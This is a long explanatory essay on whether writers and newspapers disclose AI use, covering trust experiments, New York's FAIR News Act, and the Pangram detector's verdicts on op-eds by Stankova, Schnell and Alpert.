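People can't always predict their own reactions, so researchers show them identical work with different labels. In the largest set of such studies cited here, Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants and registered their plans in advance. Disclosing AI use consistently lowered trust in the person or organisation that disclosed it. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, participants saw the use of AI as less legitimate, and trust fell whether or not they had already suspected AI use. So a writer who confirms readers' suspicions can't count on getting credit for honesty.

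The loss was smaller among people who like AI or have confidence in its accuracy, according to *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of trust in research summaries. Age, sex and other demographic traits made little difference.

The effect on judged quality is less consistent. *LLM or Human?* also describes an experiment by Rae in which an AI label didn't change how much people trusted the quality of a text but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. Results from news experiments are also mixed. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) cites one in which readers found articles labelled as AI-generated less trustworthy despite good ratings for accuracy and fairness. In another, participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate even when they were factually correct.

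Readers showed this prejudice in an experiment from before language models. They preferred news articles they believed a person had written to identical ones attributed to a computer, even where people who didn't know the source had rated the computer's articles more credible.

There is much less evidence here about persuasion. Zhang and Gosline found that people rated AI-generated advertisements above human ones, and that disclosure reduced the advantage. In a study of news headlines with pictures, an AI label made people less willing to share political stories but not other kinds. But ratings and shares are only a rough sign of whether someone has changed their mind. A reader could think less of Druckenmiller for using a chatbot and still accept his case against the Treasury, as some people on Wall Street seem to have done.

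Of the works tested in these experiments, paintings are the closest to a personal essay. When 565 people judged identical pictures, they rated those labelled "AI-generated" lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning than those labelled "human-created". The lower rating for meaning matters most for a memoir, because part of a memoir's meaning comes from the belief that somebody lived through the events and chose the words to describe them. But the label described a picture made entirely by a machine. An accurate label on Gilgan's essay would have disclosed only AI help, and readers might have reacted less negatively to it.

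A milder label probably wouldn't remove the problem. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) cites several studies in which trust in a human author fell when readers learned only that AI had contributed to the text. Researchers call this the "transparency penalty". People who know AI well tend to see its use as practical, while others may take it as a sign of incompetence or laziness. A national newspaper has both kinds of reader, so some will see a disclosure as routine and others will see it as an admission of fault.

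### Why silence often pays

Suppose that disclosing AI use costs a writer an amount *d* in trust, and that being exposed later costs a larger amount *e*. If the chance of exposure is *q*, silence has an expected cost of *qe*. A writer who cares only about reputation will therefore keep quiet whenever

*q* < *d* / *e*.

If exposure is three times as damaging as disclosure, staying silent carries less expected harm until the chance of getting caught exceeds one in three. That chance is probably far lower for most contributors. Of the 100 AI-labelled articles that Russell and colleagues checked by hand, only five carried any disclosure.

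Readers had assumed Gilgan wrote the essay entirely herself, and when her use of AI was exposed, some also doubted the rest of her account. It is hard to say how disclosing it in November 2025 would have affected her. Some readers might not have minded, but Daniel Jones might have rejected the essay, which would have hurt her more than any reader's opinion. Since May 2026, the Times's ban has made that risk much greater for freelancers. Druckenmiller had little to lose either way, which may be why he answered so readily when a reporter asked.

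Many writers would disclose anyway because they think it's right. The penalty hurts these writers, while writers who hide their use of AI keep their readers' trust unless someone catches them.

The silence also harms writers who use no AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes research on the "Replicant Effect", in which readers penalise suspected AI text when they believe they are reading a mix of AI and human writing. Newspapers now contain such a mix. If every contributor who used AI said so, readers would have more reason to trust an essay without a label, but no single contributor gains much by disclosing.

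### Statements, specific labels and exemptions

A newspaper can ask contributors to sign a statement about their use of AI. This makes exposure more damaging, because a contributor who signs a false statement has lied to an editor rather than just kept quiet. But the statement works poorly if nobody can check it. The Washington Post already asks its guest writers for one, and Pangram still flags some of their work.

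The usual statement that a contributor used no AI is also part of the problem, because someone who had a chatbot comment on a draft must either lie or give up the commission. Editors would do better to ask contributors what they used AI for, and tell them in advance which answers are acceptable. A writer determined to lie could still do so, but one who was only unsure of the rules would have a reason to tell the truth.

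Labels can also be more specific. The Financial Times told readers in a note on Ricardo Hausmann's column that he had used AI to condense a longer draft, which is much more useful than "AI was used in this article". People in the 2024 survey minded AI less in supporting tasks, so a note that AI had only a limited role should hurt the writer less than a label that lets readers imagine the worst. This is an inference from a survey, though, and readers may notice "AI" and skip the rest.

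Specific labels also depend on the writer's description of her own work, which can be vague without being dishonest. An editor relying on Gilgan's statement to The Atlantic might have written that she used chatbots for guidance and correction. An editor who also had her interview with Dupré might have added that the chatbots rephrased a sentence or two. If Pangram's score is roughly right, neither note would have given readers enough information. A detector couldn't determine how to word the label either.

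Some uses of AI should need no label. If a corrected comma required one, nearly every article would carry the same notice and readers would learn nothing from it. A newspaper can easily exempt checking spelling or asking a chatbot what an editor likes, and require a label for whole passages of AI-generated text. It is harder to decide what to do when a chatbot rewords what a person has written. A newspaper could reasonably be stricter about rewording in "Modern Love" than in a report on quarterly earnings.

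Readers seem to care about the rules for using AI as well as the labels. In a 2025 survey by Trusting News, more than 60 percent of respondents said that news organisations should use AI only if they set clear ethical policies for it, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). A public policy has the advantage of not singling out any one writer, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know about a particular essay.

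### New York's labelling bill

A law requiring labels could change the incentives, because disclosure would no longer single out only the most honest writers. New York has come closest to requiring them. In June 2026 its legislature passed the FAIR News Act, which has gone further than any other state bill on AI in the news media, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative.

The New York State Senate bill *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would require a notice on news media content that generative AI has "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". The notice would have to be conspicuous and at the top of the page, or spoken at the start of a recording. The rule would apply to any such content accessible in New York, including newsletters and podcasts as well as newspapers. A court could impose a penalty of $1,000 for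 a first offence and $5,000 for each later one, and could order a publisher to stop breaking the rule.

Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to sign or veto the bill. It was still awaiting her decision on 1 October, when the R Street Institute published *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), and no decision was public by early December. If she signs, the rule will take effect 60 days later.

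Hochul recently signed a law that requires advertisers to label AI-generated performers. But on 20 November she vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers, as Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. She objected that the bill would also apply to artistic and expressive content and might conflict with free-speech protections. That objection applies at least as strongly to a bill about newspapers. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that American law protects editorial speech more than advertising, so the law on performers is a poor precedent.

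Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, the journalists' union, supports the bill because newsrooms can change their own AI guidelines at any time and nobody can enforce them. The Times Guild made much the same complaint about the paper's handbook. Senator Patricia Fahy, who sponsored the bill, said it would protect public trust in reporting, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act Heads to Hochul for Signature* (2026). The experiments only partly support her claim. Labels would probably lower trust in the articles that carry them, and could raise trust in unlabeled articles only if readers believed publishers were obeying the law.

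Critics rightly object that the bill doesn't define "substantially". AEI's *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use* argues that this leaves the attorney general to decide how much AI use requires disclosure. The phrase "substantial use" in the Times's handbook is vague too, but a newspaper doesn't risk a fine for misjudging its own handbook. R Street expects cautious publishers to label everything or stop using AI, and thinks small papers would suffer most because they can't afford the lawyers. Those papers also have the most AI text to label, if the newspaper audit is right.

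The rule exempts content that is eligible for copyright registration from labeling, and this exemption may matter more than the definition. As R Street explains, federal guidance allows copyright in a work that contains AI-generated material if a person contributed enough of the authorship, which officials decide case by case. Gilgan's essay would almost certainly qualify on her own account of how she wrote it, and it might well qualify even if chatbots had supplied several passages. The bill would therefore not have required a label on her essay.

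Druckenmiller's op-ed is a harder case. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, so Gigot's defence that "the ideas were his" wouldn't exempt it. The op-ed might need a label if a chatbot had written nearly all of it, but not if Druckenmiller had rewritten enough himself. Fully automated articles, such as weather reports, are the most clearly covered, and the few disclosures in the newspaper audit already appeared on articles of this kind.

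Deciding which side of the line an op-ed falls on would require evidence of how it was written. The bill would let the attorney general subpoena that evidence, presumably including drafts and chat logs. A state official could then demand a newspaper's unpublished material to find out who worded an opinion piece.

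## August to December 2026: more flagged essays and a denial at the Times

While New York's labelling bill waited for the governor, readers were checking published writing for AI text. On 13 September 2026 the technology investor David Sacks posted on X, and within minutes people had run his post through the AI detector Pangram, according to *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026). Pangram classified the post as entirely AI-generated, and Sacks replied that such detectors are bogus. *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a "crusade" by people who hunt for AI text in publications and on the web.

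These checks vary a lot in quality. Many consist of a single screenshot, which can be faked. Whitcomb reproduces an October exchange in which Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, asked someone on X why they had "photoshopped the results page".

*The Opinion Section has an AI Problem* (2026), a letter to the editor of The Amherst Student, a college newspaper, is more careful. Its writer used two detectors and concluded that many of the paper's opinion writers were letting AI do too much, but still hoped the thoughts in their pieces were their own. Both detectors analyze only the prose, so they would also flag an article in which a language model had just reworded the author's ideas.

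### Two authors who admitted to some AI use

On 15 August the San Francisco Standard published an op-ed by Zvezdelina Stankova, who teaches mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, arguing that the university admits students who can't do middle school mathematics. By her figures, the share of her Calculus I students who were ready or nearly ready for the course fell from 71 percent before 2020, when applicants still had to submit test scores, to 26 percent in 2023. Pangram then classed about 33 percent of the op-ed as AI-generated or AI-assisted. A post about this by Chris Hoofnagle, a Berkeley law professor, drew almost three million views, according to The Next Web's *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners*.

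Stankova told the Daily Californian that she had used AI to help edit the piece. She added that several hundred person-hours of human work had gone into it, about 80 of them hers. The hours don't settle much, since a chatbot can reword in seconds a paragraph that took a week to think through. But her account fits the score, because Pangram counts AI-assisted passages and editing alone could produce 33 percent. (The Next Web calls the score a probability estimate, but Pangram's percentage is an estimated share of the text.)

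Hannes Bajohr, who teaches German at Berkeley and writes about machine authorship, said that without a disclosure the episode "seems like deception". His objection holds even if AI only edited the text. It doesn't affect her figures, which come from her own classroom tests, because their accuracy doesn't depend on who worded the text.

The second case ended with the resignation of Santiago Schnell, the provost, or chief academic officer, of Dartmouth College. On 9 August The Washington Post published his guest column on AI cheating, in which he argued that a degree should show what students can do independently. Pangram labelled it 100 percent AI. Schnell made an admission similar to the one in the first case, telling Semafor that the essay came from his own thinking and that he had then used ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments" and check the grammar. He also pointed to several rounds of editing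 by the Post, and to evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers like him.

Two student reporters then used Pangram to check the academic articles and opinion pieces Schnell had published in 2026. The Dartmouth's *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026) reported on 21 September that the median score was 96 percent. Schnell said that he used AI for "making writing processes more efficient" and that it was no substitute for his own "intellectual judgment or authorship".

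He may have believed this. Ronacher writes that people who use a language model as a writing assistant have probably seen Pangram rate their posts 100 percent AI "even though you don't feel like they are". A writer who supplied the argument and approved every change can feel like the author even if most of the phrasing came from the model.

In September Dartmouth's president asked an independent, faculty-led committee to review Schnell's use of AI, and on 28 October she announced that it had finished, according to Dartmouth's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026). Unlike the people running Pangram, the committee could read his remaining chat logs. It concluded that he had "used AI to meaningfully alter his writing", had not been forthcoming about it and "fell short" of the college's standards of academic integrity. The finding covered the Post column, according to ABC News' *Dartmouth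 provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026). Schnell resigned on the day of the announcement, according to Palmer's *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* (2026).

The detector had correctly indicated AI use, and Schnell had at first understated it, at least in the committee's judgement. But altering someone's writing is different from composing it, so the committee's conclusion doesn't show that a machine wrote every sentence of a column that scored 100 percent. His case also shows that a writer who admits to some AI use, as Gilgan did, may still be understating it, though the provost's chat logs can't establish whether she was.

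### Jonathan Alpert's op-ed

On 25 November 2026 The New York Times published an op-ed by Jonathan Alpert, a psychotherapist and author, who argued against cutting off relatives over their politics. Readers posted Pangram results that attributed more than 70 percent of it to AI. Harrison Dupré (2026), the Futurism reporter who had interviewed Gilgan, repeated the test in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* and got the same result. This rules out a doctored screenshot, but it doesn't independently confirm the result, because both tests used the same program.

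A score in the seventies is below the 80 percent at which Pangram labels a whole text "AI". Pangram gave higher scores to several of Alpert's other articles from 2026 that Futurism tested, judging over 90 percent of their text to be AI-generated. A handful scored 100 percent, including one for the sports site Outkick and one for the Daily Wire. Pangram rated his articles from the 2010s, including a 2012 opinion piece in the Times, as 100 percent human.

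Alpert says Pangram is wrong. He told Harrison Dupré that he hadn't used AI to write the Times essay or any of the others, and that he was "fully aware" of the paper's ban on generative AI. He said that the ideas came from his clinical work and that the essay went through several rounds of revision with the paper's editors. He suspected that some of the criticism was politically motivated.

Harrison Dupré also asked him whether AI had generated or edited any of the published text. He answered, "I wrote the article myself," and said that he occasionally accepts automatic spelling and grammar suggestions in his email or word processor. An ordinary spellchecker isn't generative AI and would probably change too little to explain a score above 70. Accepting many suggestions from newer tools that rephrase whole sentences could explain more of the score, but nothing he said indicates that he did.

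The Times didn't respond to Futurism's request for comment. In August it had declined to comment to Semafor on another guest essay that Pangram labelled AI. Jen Easterly, who wrote that essay and is a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, didn't respond either.

### Comparing an author's old and new work

The older articles are the most interesting evidence against Alpert. A detector's error rate is an average across many writers, and it might wrongly flag some people's writing far more often than that. If Alpert were one of them, several flagged articles would be only slightly stronger evidence than one, since the same habits would trigger the detector each time. But those habits should also have triggered it on the articles from 2012.

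Comparing a writer's newer work with his older work controls for traits that stay the same, such as his first language, education and profession. The comparison can therefore test an objection like Schnell's, because someone who learned English as a second language was also writing in a second language ten years earlier. Alpert's two Times pieces are a particularly good pair because both are opinion articles for the same newspaper.

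The comparison is stronger when more old pieces are tested. If Pangram wrongly flags a share *f* of the articles an author writes unaided, and its errors are independent, the chance that *n* of them all pass is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Five articles would all pass 5 percent of the time even if *f* were 45 percent, so five clean results are compatible with a high error rate for that author. Thirty clean results would lower that limit to about 10 percent. Harrison Dupré doesn't say how many of Alpert's older pieces Futurism tested. But even at a 45 percent error rate, four recent articles written unaided would all be flagged only about 4 percent of the time, so a quirk Alpert already had in the 2010s is a poor explanation for his 2026 scores.

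A quirk he acquired later is harder to rule out, and that is roughly his own explanation. He said he couldn't account for the discrepancy, but that his writing had "evolved" since his newspaper column, which ran from 2006 to about 2012, and that many editors had helped shape it. Over about fourteen years, a writer can become smoother and more formulaic with practice, or absorb phrases from AI text, which is now common.

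If his style changed gradually, his articles from 2018 to 2022 should score somewhat higher than the one from 2012, even though few writers had a chatbot in those years. A sudden jump in 2023 or later would be much harder to explain by practice. The newspaper audit found such a jump in the work of ten veteran reporters, but the researchers had picked them because Pangram had already flagged them. Futurism reported only on articles from the 2010s and from 2026, so its results fit both patterns. Recent articles by writers who can show that they worked without AI would provide another test. If their scores had risen too, the cause might be a general change in how people write.

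Editing by the Times can't explain all the high scores, because articles in other publications scored even higher. The experiments described earlier also suggest that ordinary human editing barely changes the kind of score Pangram gives. But the Times's 2025 guidance let staff use an approved AI tool to tighten a paragraph, and if an editor did that to a guest essay, its score might rise even if the author hadn't used a chatbot. There is no evidence that this happened to Alpert's op-ed.

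Such a comparison also works only if the old text is actually old. Whitcomb describes an academic who complained that Pangram had flagged her papers from 2016 and earlier. Another user worked out that she had tested an abstract of about 200 words from an online archive, and Whitcomb doubts that she wrote the abstract before AI arrived.

### Whether the detector had already seen the old articles

Pangram is trained on human-written texts, and a newspaper article from 2012 is an obvious candidate for inclusion. If Alpert's article was among them, the program may have learned to label that particular article human, and the clean result would be weak evidence about his style.

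Several people have tested whether Pangram does well on old writing only because it has memorised the text. For *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the organiser of a romance book community bought 45 forgotten books that had no ebook on Amazon and no copy on the Internet Archive. The organiser scanned the pages, converted them to text and ran nearly 2.9 million words through Pangram, which divided them into 8,029 segments and flagged four. Pangram made no mistakes on the books' own words. All four flags were on text that the conversion software, itself an AI model, had invented, such as a table in Chinese on a blank page.

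Old student work is closer in date to Alpert's articles. Stefan Sciaraffa, a philosopher at McMaster University, ran hundreds of his students' essays from 2022 and earlier through Pangram, and it flagged none of them, according to Leiter Reports' *AI cheating and pangram redux* (2026). Such essays usually aren't published, so Pangram is unlikely to have trained on them. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* reports that Pangram also flagged none of one course's 278 reading responses from before ChatGPT. That result is weaker evidence because the responses were on web pages that could be crawled, so Pangram could have trained on them.

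Pangram evidently doesn't need to have seen a human text to recognise it as human. Its human rating of Alpert's 2012 essay is therefore probably not due to memorisation, though nobody outside the company knows whether the essay was in the training data. Alpert could remove the doubt by testing something he wrote in those years and never published, such as an abandoned chapter or a long email. The test could also help him, because a high AI score on an unpublished text from 2012 would be strong evidence that Pangram misclassifies his prose. Memorisation could only make the old articles look more human than they should, so it wouldn't raise the AI scores of the new ones.

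### A score and a denial

Gilgan admitted that she had used AI, but people still argued about how much of the wording came from it. The only public evidence about Alpert is the scores and his denial, so whether he used AI at all is unresolved. The comparison with the old articles makes his scores more incriminating than hers was on its own, since nobody has published a similar comparison for her. But her admission was better evidence of AI use than any score.

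Outsiders can learn very little from his denial, as with Gilgan's, but it would be unfair to hold that against him. The ban also leaves him with fewer explanations he can offer than Stankova had. She could say that AI had only edited her op-ed, but a Times contributor who said so would be admitting to a violation.

Alpert told Harrison Dupré that he was concerned about how easily people can make these accusations and how hard it is to defend against them. Someone with a detector can make one in a few seconds. Alpert is right that defending against one is hard, because the writer has to show that something didn't happen.

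### What drafts and logs could prove

The Times should already have the draft that Alpert submitted, which makes it the easiest record to check. Its editors could compare the draft with the published essay and run both through Pangram without needing anything from Alpert. If the draft scored 10 percent and the published version 70, the editing would be the cause. If both scored 70, the editing wouldn't be the cause, but that wouldn't prove that Alpert had used AI.

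For that, they would need to see how the draft came about. Many word processors keep a version history, which can show an essay growing over several days as its author tries out sentences and deletes them. This is good evidence of human work, especially if the phrases readers find suspicious appear gradually. If 900 polished words arrive at once, a chatbot may have written them, but people also paste in text from a notes app or an older file. Someone could also fake a history by slowly retyping a chatbot's answer with a few false starts.

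Chat logs are better evidence that a chatbot wrote something than that it didn't. A log in which a chatbot produces a paragraph that later appears in print is close to conclusive. An empty log proves little, because the writer may have deleted conversations or used another account. Dartmouth's committee had only the available logs, but they helped it reach a finding. A complete log could be the best defence for an author who used a chatbot only for comments, as Gilgan says she mostly did.

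Dartmouth could investigate Schnell because it employed him. A newspaper can't demand a guest author's files, but it could make keeping drafts a condition of publication and ask for them only after a credible complaint. Alpert asked whether writers are "now expected to spend additional time documenting their writing process" in case they have to defend it. Saving old versions takes almost no time with modern software, but people who write in notebooks, dictate, or delete their drafts would look suspicious for no good reason.

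The larger harm is to privacy. Drafts contain material the author decided not to publish, and chat logs can be as intimate as a diary. Gilgan's might include things about her son and her former husband that she chose to leave out. Alpert draws on his work with patients, so an early draft could contain details he removed to protect them. He would then have a duty not to hand it over, even if it might help his case.
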